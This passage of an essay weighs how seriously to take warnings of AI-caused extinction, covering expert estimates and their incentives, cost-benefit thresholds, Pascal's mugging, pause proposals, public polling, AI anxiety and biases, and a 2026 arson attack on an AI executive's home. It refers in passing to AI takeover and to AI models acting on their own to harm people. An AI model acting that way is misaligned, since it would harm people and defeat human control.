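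Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders of "existential risks to humanity" in its registration statement, which contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Companies list even remote dangers in such documents, partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned. The disclosure is therefore poor evidence either that the danger is large or that the company uses it as a slogan.

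A better reason for suspicion is that executives who talk about a 10–25% risk keep building AI. They may still be sincere. An executive who thinks the risk is 20% if only his rivals build superintelligence, and 18% if his company does too, has a reason to continue. But continuing also makes him very rich, so others have good reason to question how he arrived at the 18%.

Talk of extinction, Lennard writes in *The Intercept*, is a convenient way to avoid discussing data centers and AI weapons, and it came just as opposition to both data centers and AI in classrooms was growing. Her argument, like Luccioni and LaCroix's version of the complaint, depends on how large the risk is, but not on what executives believe. Whether such talk makes the public care less about present harms is a separate question, and researchers who tested it by experiment found no sign that it does.

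### Interested and disinterested witnesses

The charge that warnings about AI are marketing is best understood as a claim that they are weak evidence. If a person would say the same thing whether or not it was true, hearing it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Suppose an executive has a 60% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is serious and a 50% chance if it isn't, because warnings are good for business. A listener who gave serious danger a 5% chance should raise that to 5.9% after hearing the warning. The business motive leaves the warning as very weak evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence of safety.

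Warnings are harder to dismiss when the speaker risks losing money by making them. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. The company later let him keep his shares. Such people may gain attention, and Marcus points out that groups worried about extinction have attracted a great deal of funding, but their warnings are unlikely to be an attempt to sell AI.

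The sacrifices people make for a belief are much stronger evidence that they hold it sincerely than that it is true. Some of William Miller's followers left their crops to rot in the fields in 1844 because they expected the world to end before winter.

Counting only the estimates of people with little to gain either way removes some of the noise but leaves most of the disagreement. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a professor and one of the most cited scientists alive, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. The superforecasters of 2022, who also had nothing to gain financially, put the chance of extinction at 0.38%. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the average estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 points of that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

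The same test applies to reassurance. Most industries have made money by playing down dangers, as Kayser-Bril's examples show. Tobacco companies did so, nuclear companies minimized the risk of accidents, and in a trial in March 2026 experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. An AI company that expects to sell its systems to hospitals and armies has a clear reason to call them safe. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of extinction from AI below 0.01%, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and then founded his own AI company. A critic who discounts Amodei's warning because Amodei sells AI has to discount LeCun's reassurance too, though LeCun's ties to the industry are not a reason to reject his estimate.

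Sam Altman once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but in July 2026 he expected the singularity to be "hugely positive". A listener who believes whichever remark suits her own view is citing him without letting his judgment influence hers.

### Using testimony without being led by it

The woman with the 5% estimate could reasonably start from a group's forecast of the event she fears, by the date she has in mind. She should choose the group before she sees its forecast, so that she isn't tempted to pick one that agrees with her. Individual witnesses can then change her mind about things they have seen themselves. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan, for example, might make her more pessimistic about alignment, but his 10% is one more opinion. If ten of his colleagues repeat that figure, she should ask how many of them reached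 it independently.

Her 5% is a little above the AI specialists' 2022 estimate and Metaculus's 2026 estimate, more than ten times the superforecasters' figure, and well below Hubinger's. So it isn't eccentric, though she can't claim that experts have established it. An estimate of one in a million needs more explanation, because even the superforecasters' median was 3,800 times higher. Someone who is 95% sure of extinction would have to explain why no broad survey or tournament has produced a median anywhere near that.

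## How large must a risk be to warrant alarm and costly action?

The woman with the 5% estimate thinks humanity will probably survive, and so do most of the experts who have given estimates. But "it probably won't happen" is a poor reason to ignore a danger. Airliners have more than one engine, even though a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours. Before each flight, the pilots also plan what to do if an engine stops during take-off, although they will probably never need the plan. Gregory Lewis gives this example in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, and adds that people admire pilots for such diligence.

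### The threshold

Suppose an event has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a measure costing C would remove a share r of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − r)pL, but someone has to pay C. The measure is therefore worth its cost when rpL is greater than C, or

p > C/(rL).

If a measure costs 1 unit of money and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000 units, it is worth its cost when the probability of the loss is above 1%. If the loss would be 100,000 units, the threshold is 0.01%. A measure that passes this test is better than doing nothing, but there may be a better use for the money.

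In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. He compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's GDP.

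Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years would cost about $8,500 per American. If this removed a tenth of the risk of extinction, it would be worth the cost at any probability of extinction above 0.85%. If it removed half the risk, the threshold would fall to 0.17%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% lies between the two, so whether they should support the spending depends on how much it would reduce the risk.

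In Jones's main scenario, where the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. This counts only people alive now. He also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly when the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Those percentages depend on the ranges he chose for his inputs. The effect of spending is the hardest input to justify, because nobody knows how much risk a year's GDP would remove.

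### When the loss has no limit

As the loss L grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so a large enough loss makes any probability sufficient, however small. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to kill an enormous number of simulated people. A number that takes only a few symbols to write can be large enough to outweigh any reasonable doubt about the stranger's honesty. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that mechanically multiplied probabilities by stakes would pay the stranger, and would neglect everything else because of such threats. He was sure that this was wrong but couldn't say why.

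*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

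Pascal's conclusion is hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, begins with a person on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. Suppose someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, which looks like an excellent trade. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting any extra life is about one in five sextillion (a 5 followed by 21 zeros).

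Someone who makes every swap has given up a certain year for almost nothing, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Someone who refuses a swap is timid, because they turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to approve of every swap and still prefer the first ticket to the last. That means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

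A person who accepts the result of the multiplication is reckless in this sense and has to pay the mugger. Putting a ceiling on L avoids this, because the mugger can then no longer offset an arbitrarily low probability by naming a bigger number. But near the ceiling, extra victims hardly matter. If the ceiling is close to the value of ten billion lives, a disaster that kills a trillion people counts as barely worse than one that kills ten billion.

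Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Lewis shows the problem with an example. He estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. If people could ignore a risk that small, they would never have to look. Yet someone who crosses this way once a day for sixty years has about a one in six chance of serious injury. Whether a risk falls below the cutoff therefore depends on whether someone considers each exposure separately or adds them together.

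A reader of Lewis's essay suggested discounting probabilities because they are speculative, not because they are small. A one-in-a-trillion chance that astronomers have calculated from good data would count in full, while the mugger's would count for almost nothing because it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. I think this is the most sensible response, but someone has to judge how speculative each estimate is, and estimates of AI risk are partly speculative too. Lewis would instead lower the estimate itself to reflect that doubt, so a person who finds the whole subject outlandish might go from 5% to 0.5%, but should then take the 0.5% seriously.

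The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can set the theory aside when enormous values lead it to bad results. That is reasonable for Pascal's mugging, but anyone who does this needs another way to decide, and will be tempted to set the theory aside whenever its answer is inconvenient.

### Are warnings about AI a mugging?

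People who warn about AI usually reply that their estimates aren't tiny. Yudkowsky came to regret coining the term "Pascal's mugging" because people applied it to any argument with high stakes, although Pascal's reasoning fails because the probability is low. Lewis thinks dangers with a probability of at least one in a million should be weighed in the ordinary way, and a 5% risk is 50,000 times more likely than that.

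The reply is incomplete because the formula contains r as well as p. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, an essay from April 2026, describes a case in which God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still plainly a mugging, because paying the stranger is extremely unlikely to help.

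For a government that can regulate companies and fund research, r may be fairly large, but for one person it is much smaller. Suppose the woman with the 5% estimate spends an hour writing to her representative about AI safety. She has about 400,000 hours left to live, so if she counts only her own life, the letter must lower the risk of extinction by more than one in 400,000 to be worth the hour, which is hardly plausible. If she counts everyone alive, a reduction of one in three quadrillion is enough, but that looks like the kind of tiny probability the mugger relies on.

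She can avoid the problem by thinking of her letter as part of a campaign. If 10,000 people together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average, which is well worth an hour. Voters and safety inspectors are in the same position. Her reasoning is sound only if the campaign has a realistic chance of working, and she should have evidence for that beyond the size of the stakes.

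Without such evidence, multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of lives can support opposite actions. In the philosopher Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses plausible facts about humanity's long future to argue that Pascal should buy him a pint. If 10²⁰ people might live in the future, even a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of securing their existence is worth as much as saving 100,000 lives. But the same arithmetic would support keeping the money if that were just as likely to secure their existence.

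### Precaution in every direction

Many governments deal with uncertain dangers by appealing to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, they agreed on a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version fits the threshold formula because it only rules out demanding proof before acting. That demand let British officials ignore asbestos for decades, a case the European Environment Agency later cited as a lesson.

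The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk, and calls for regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this "leads in no directions at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all. For example, strict drug testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but people die while they wait for good ones.

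Applied to AI, the strong version forbids building a superintelligence, because nobody can show that it would be safe. It also forbids a worldwide ban, because nobody can show that a ban wouldn't cost millions of lives or lead to tyranny. Someone who invokes it against only one of these has already decided which danger matters more and needs to explain why.

Sunstein also argues, in *Probability Neglect* (2002), that people often overreact because when a danger arouses strong emotions, they focus on the outcome and lose sight of how unlikely it is. In one experiment, people asked for about as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain shock. In another, people given a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove the risk than to remove one a tenth as large.

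Overreaction can kill people as well as waste money. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, mention people who drive because they are afraid to fly, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. Someone who is afraid of AI can check for probability neglect by asking what she would do differently if the risk were 0.05% instead of 5%. If she would do nothing differently, the probability isn't affecting her decisions.

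People also neglect probabilities in the other direction, ignoring a danger when nothing reminds them of it. Sunstein allows for this in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), where he supports special precautions against worst cases. People sometimes fail to see how much even a small chance of a catastrophic loss matters. Politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any definite probability, so there is no p to put into the formula.

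In that last situation, some people recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case. This works well if only one option could end in catastrophe. It is less helpful with AI, because going ahead could end in extinction and a ban could end in a world government that nobody can remove. Someone who follows the rule and thinks extinction is worse will choose the ban, even if the tyranny is a thousand times more likely than extinction.

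In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein suggests that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. This means spending a little now so that they can still act once they know more.

### What a pause would cost

Pausing development of the most advanced AI systems would remove some of the risk and delay some of the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress but still thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

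About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that a one-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people, and that AI arriving a year sooner would have prevented a tenth of that year's deaths. The pause would then allow 6.2 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and the threshold is 6.2 million divided by 800 million (a tenth of 8 billion), or about 0.8%. If AI would have prevented all of that year's deaths, the threshold is 7.8%. The woman with the 5% estimate should therefore support the pause under the first assumption and oppose it under the second.

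Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is very optimistic about medicine. He supposes that a superintelligence that went well would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives people longer lives on average as long as the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies

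(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's simplest model of this choice, a launch risk of 5% justifies a delay of about seven months if research halves the risk every year, and no delay if research lowers it by a tenth a year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year, the best delay is more than nine years. These figures are based only on the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent should be willing to wait much longer. Bostrom leaves the question of future generations for later work.

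A pause could also concentrate power, because someone would have to enforce it. Suppose enforcement creates a 0.5% chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. That risk is equivalent to 40 million expected deaths, and it raises the first threshold from 0.8% to 5.8%, which is enough to reverse the woman's decision. But a race to superintelligence could concentrate power too, in whichever company or country wins. If a pause made that outcome less likely, the threshold would fall again.

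Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, and a ban could drive it underground or into less cooperative countries. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards. If the pause came too early, people might refuse to support another later, when it would help. Problems like these reduce r. If they are bad enough, a pause increases the danger, and no value of p can justify it.

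### One estimate, many policies

There is a lot that governments and companies can do short of a pause. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates progress in making AI safe from the ability to measure how dangerous it is, and both from the ability to hold back its development. With invented figures and a loss of 100,000, the thresholds might look like this:

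| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 2 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Monitoring, and preparations for a pause | 20 | 5% | 0.4% |
| One-year pause | 600 | 10% | 6% |
| Permanent ban | 30,000 | 60% | 50% |

On these figures, someone who puts the risk at 5% should support research and monitoring but oppose the pause and the ban. Someone else who agrees about the 5% but thinks a pause would remove 20% of the risk should support the pause, because the threshold for supporting it is then 3%. People can therefore disagree about a pause even if they agree about how dangerous AI is.

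The proposals made in 2026 vary just as much. In July, AI workers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter calling for the tools for an international slowdown, which amounts to securing the option Sunstein describes. One signatory warned that a badly executed slowdown could make things worse. The same month, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China could verify, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the United States might start with its own companies. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill combining an immediate pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

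These positions are easily confused. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had to explain that a 2025 statement on superintelligence, signed by prominent people, was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. Bostrom did as much as anyone to make people worry about superintelligence. Without assuming that the danger is small, he now argues for moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and pausing only briefly before using it.

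## How common is fear of AI catastrophe, and what does it do to people?

Like the woman with the 5% estimate, many Americans say they worry about AI catastrophe. On September 30, 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. But people can tell a pollster they are concerned and then not think about the subject again for months.

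### What people tell pollsters

The exact question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Even a very small risk fits the words "could potentially". Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% may well be somewhat concerned, and someone who puts it at 90% can't choose anything stronger than "very concerned". Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk, but the answers don't show how large they think it is.

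Fewer people agree when pollsters word the question more strongly. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3, on whether extinction because of AI is likely. The voters also named their two most important issues.

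| What Americans said in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival (September) | 73% |
| Very concerned about this (September) | 38% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race (March) | 41% |
| Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI (May–June) | 27% |
| Name AI as one of their top two issues (May–June) | 6% |

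Wording can't explain all of the gap between 73% and 41%. Quinnipiac's poll came after the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and YouGov's came before both. YouGov also draws on a panel that people sign up to join, and Roser leaves such opt-in polls out of his comparison. In one such opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to people it had recruited at random, 3% did.

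A quarter of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction was likely and still didn't put AI among their top two issues. Some of them may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. Others may think politicians can't do anything about it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. In late October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, not AI, according to Saad (2026) in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

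Other polls measure attitudes that people could hold without fearing a catastrophe. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that of the 2,140 adults AP-NORC interviewed between September 24 and 28, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Someone worried about her job or her electricity bill would also say "too quickly". In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI.

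Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and in all five more Americans were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depends on the answers people can choose from. When Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good.

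Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, and nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the figure rose from 38% to 52% (Pew Research Center, 2026). OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about two weeks before the 2022 survey, so many people first heard of it between the two surveys. Since 2023, the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, while AI went from making mistakes in school algebra to solving open problems in mathematics, so people's unease doesn't simply depend on how capable AI has become. But Pew's latest survey was in June, and concerns were rising quickly by late September, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

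Americans are also more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Across the 32 countries in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness are about equally common, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. The same people often feel both, without necessarily contradicting themselves. A person can expect AI to cure her mother's illness and still see a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

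### When worry becomes a clinical problem

These questions don't measure whether fear of AI keeps people awake or stops them from working. Caroline Hickman and colleagues asked something like this about climate change in a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, published in 2021. Of those surveyed, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The second figure is more useful for estimating how many people may need help.

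Psychologists have developed questionnaires for AI anxiety, but these mostly measure worries other than fear of catastrophe. Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang published a widely used one in 2019, after testing it on 301 people. Respondents rate 21 statements from 1 to 7. Wang and Wang found that the answers fell into four groups, which concern learning to use AI, AI replacing people at work, AI getting out of control or being open to misuse, and humanoid robots being scary.

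Only four of the 21 statements belong to the group about control and misuse. Suppose someone gives each of those four a 7 because she is terrified of losing control of AI, and everything else a 1 because she likes robots and enjoys learning new software. Her total is 45 out of 147. Someone who is mildly uneasy about everything and answers 3 throughout scores 63, so he looks more anxious than she does. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the four groups separately, but no statement mentions extinction, and none is about sleep or work.

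Jwaher Alkhalifah and colleagues asked about dread more directly in a 2024 online survey of 300 people in Saudi Arabia. They found that 96% of respondents had a fear of death related to advances in AI, and 93% feared condemnation. In the theologian Paul Tillich's account of existential anxiety, which uses these categories, condemnation means that people judge themselves to have failed morally, with or without a machine involved. The 93% figure therefore need not reflect Conway's eschatological technophobia, although the two sound similar. Numbers this high are also a sign that the survey recorded agreement with gloomy statements, because employers and doctors would have noticed if 96% of people were seriously distressed about dying because of AI.

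Clinicians look mainly at how the worry affects the person. The usual diagnosis for persistent worry is generalized anxiety disorder. The American diagnostic manual requires excessive worry about a number of things, on more days than not, for at least six months. The person must also find the worry hard to control and have at least three of six symptoms, such as poor sleep, muscle tension or trouble concentrating. The worry must cause serious distress or make it hard to function at work, at home or with other people. Someone who worries only about AI doesn't fit this description exactly, but may still need help.

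A therapist can usually tell whether a fear is excessive without estimating the danger, although in principle the word requires an estimate. A woman waiting for a biopsy result may have a 30% chance of cancer. If she searches her body for lumps forty times a day and can no longer look after her children, she has a problem that deserves treatment, even though cancer is a real danger. Similarly, a man who reads AI forecasts until four every morning isn't making extinction any less likely, whatever its probability.

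The woman with the 5% estimate has a brother who is certain that machines will kill everyone in 2040. If he sleeps well and enjoys his job, he has an unjustified belief but no disorder. Her colleague, who can't say what he is afraid of, may be suffering more than either of them. Her own mistake about her pension isn't a symptom. If she did become ill with worry, a therapist could help her without persuading her that AI is safe, which therapists are in no position to know. Her recovery wouldn't be evidence that the danger was small.

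### How fear becomes inflated

In November 2026, Microsoft's services, several large banks, the American air traffic system and an internal National Security Agency network all had outages within days of one another. Many people suspected a single hidden attacker, perhaps an AI. Michael Shermer, who founded *Skeptic* magazine and has examined supposed conspiracies for decades, reviewed the cases in *AI Apocalypse Redux* (2026). He found mostly ordinary causes, including a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and an overloaded network at the aviation authority.

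Clusters like this are more common than people expect. If major outages happen independently, at an average of one a week, the chance of five or more in any given week is only 0.4%, but such a week should still come along about once every five years. Someone who lives through it will find it very hard to believe that the events are unconnected.

Shermer explains the suspicion with a story about Lucy, a human ancestor who hears a rustle in the grass. She loses little if she mistakes the wind for a predator, but she dies if she makes the opposite mistake. He argues that natural selection therefore favored ancestors who saw patterns everywhere, a habit he calls "patternicity", and who imagined dangerous agents behind them.

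This is a plausible account of why people get frightened too easily, but it doesn't show that Lucy is making a mistake. If running away does her 1 unit of harm and a predator would do her 1,000, she should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.1%. She could run from nothing 99 times out of 100 and still be behaving sensibly. She would be mistaken if she believed each time that there *was* a predator, or if she kept running once it did her much more harm. People who want to pause AI have to show that the harm from a pause would be small enough to justify it, as it was with Lucy's detour, and that isn't obvious.

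Real agents were also behind some of the events Shermer discusses. French authorities blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for a hack that overheated supermarket refrigerators across Europe, and North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Shermer thinks AI has made hackers more effective, so it may have contributed to attacks like these without planning them. The people who attributed the events to a single culprit were wrong, but they had noticed a real increase in hacking.

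Vivid examples can also mislead, because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of a case. A person who has seen *The Terminator* five times can picture a war with robots in detail, but that doesn't make such a war more likely.

Repetition has a similar effect. In 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students came to rate the repeated statements as more likely to be true, including the false ones. Someone who reads "AI could kill us all" in a dozen newspapers may therefore find it more convincing each time, even if all twelve articles are about the same post on X. Repeatedly reading "AI is only a tool" should have the same effect.

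Groups can also push their members further in the direction they already lean. In an experiment that Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published in 1969, French students liked Charles de Gaulle more after discussing him together. After discussing Americans, whom they already somewhat disliked, they liked them even less. In the same way, AI safety researchers who share a house might raise their estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe from 10% to 30%, while skeptics who share an office might go from an estimate of 1% to dismissing the risk altogether.

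Politics may be influencing how people in both parties answer. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. Extinction would be equally bad for both groups, and few of them can have studied the evidence closely enough to explain such a gap. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump opposes slowing AI down. Some people may therefore be answering partly according to what they think of him.

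### How fear becomes deflated

Other biases make people less afraid than the evidence warrants. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examine why years of warnings about extinction hadn't produced a mass movement. They take the danger as established and want the public to demand regulation.

Trippenbach and colleagues' first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever reminded them. A message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then get attention and be rejected almost at once. The evidence for the theory is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, since a large multi-lab replication project failed to reproduce one of its classic results. People do avoid unpleasant subjects, though, such as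 writing a will.

The second explanation is that people have poor intuition for exponential growth. Suppose the length of task an AI can complete doubles every seven months and has just gone from half an hour to one hour. Someone who expects it to grow by another half hour every seven months will predict a length of a little over five hours in five years' time. If the doubling continues, the length will be about 380 hours. But it is also a mistake to assume that a doubling will continue. In the first weeks of an epidemic, cases may double every few days, but they can't keep doubling because there are only so many people to infect.

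People also engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so it feels more abstract than losing a job. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through three years of open letters, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

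In 1983 the television film *The Day After* frightened Americans about nuclear war, which could also kill almost everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues address this counterexample in a footnote, replying that people at the time had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, people can face the idea of mass death quite well when they have something concrete to imagine, and their habit of avoiding the thought of death is less of an obstacle than it first seemed.

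Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings about extinction. They pass over the simpler explanation that many people have heard the warning and think it probably won't come true. In research they cite, the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. To call that a bias, they would need evidence that the risk is larger than the public thinks, which the psychology of death can't provide.

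Shermer can explain why people would see a dangerous agent where there was none, and Trippenbach and colleagues can explain why people would ignore a real one. Someone who accepts both explanations knows that films may have raised her estimate of the risk from AI and that her dislike of thinking about death may have lowered it. She doesn't know which effect was stronger, so she can't correct her estimate by adding up biases and has to go back to the evidence about AI.

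### Do extinction stories distract people from other harms?

Luccioni and LaCroix, like several other critics, argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. Everyone then reported how much various risks worried them.

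Reading headlines about extinction made people more concerned about AI catastrophe but did not lower their concern about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the risks of AI. In all groups, people were more worried about present harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make ordinary people care less about other harms. But the participants answered right after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do. They also don't test whether politicians get distracted. Voters can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and any it spends on superintelligence can't go to facial recognition. Critics who blame the industry for diverting lawmakers need evidence about how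 lawmakers spend their time.

### Violence and vandalism

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate, and nobody was hurt. Police later arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. His lawyer said he had been having a mental health crisis. If the prosecutors' account is right, fear of extinction seems to have been part of the motive, but it's impossible to tell from a document how large a part it played.

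PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, condemned the attack. The suspect had posted on its public chat server, but the group said he had no role in the organization. Altman wrote afterwards that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

The vandals who have attacked buildings seem to have had motives other than fear of extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists damaged Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and left the slogan "BURN THE DATA CENTERS". Graffiti on another building in the city called for "social war on the smart city" next to an anarchist symbol. Neither slogan mentions extinction. Mila was also an odd target for anyone who feared extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about it.

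An attack by a believer is not evidence for or against the belief. If 27% of the roughly 170 million registered voters in the United States think extinction by AI is likely, as in Jain's poll, that is about 46 million people. If one in ten million of them turned violent in a given year, there would be four or five attacks, whether AI was harmless or deadly. In 1859 John Brown and his followers killed several people in a raid meant to start a slave revolt, and slavery was as wrong as he thought. In 2016 a man fired a rifle inside a Washington pizzeria because he falsely believed that politicians were abusing children there.

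Someone who commits such an attack has to think both that the danger is high and that the attack will reduce it. A fire at one executive's gate doesn't remove any model, chip or rival company, and it gives people who dislike the warnings an excuse to stop listening to them.

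## Which criteria separate a well-founded warning from an inflated one?

Someone who hears a new warning about AI usually can't redo the research behind it, so they need signs that are quick to check and more common in sound warnings than in inflated ones. Three recent proposals for such signs come from writers who think people fear superintelligence too much. The proposals may still be right, but the writers' view is a reason to apply them to reassurances about AI as well.

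### The Karlsruhe questions

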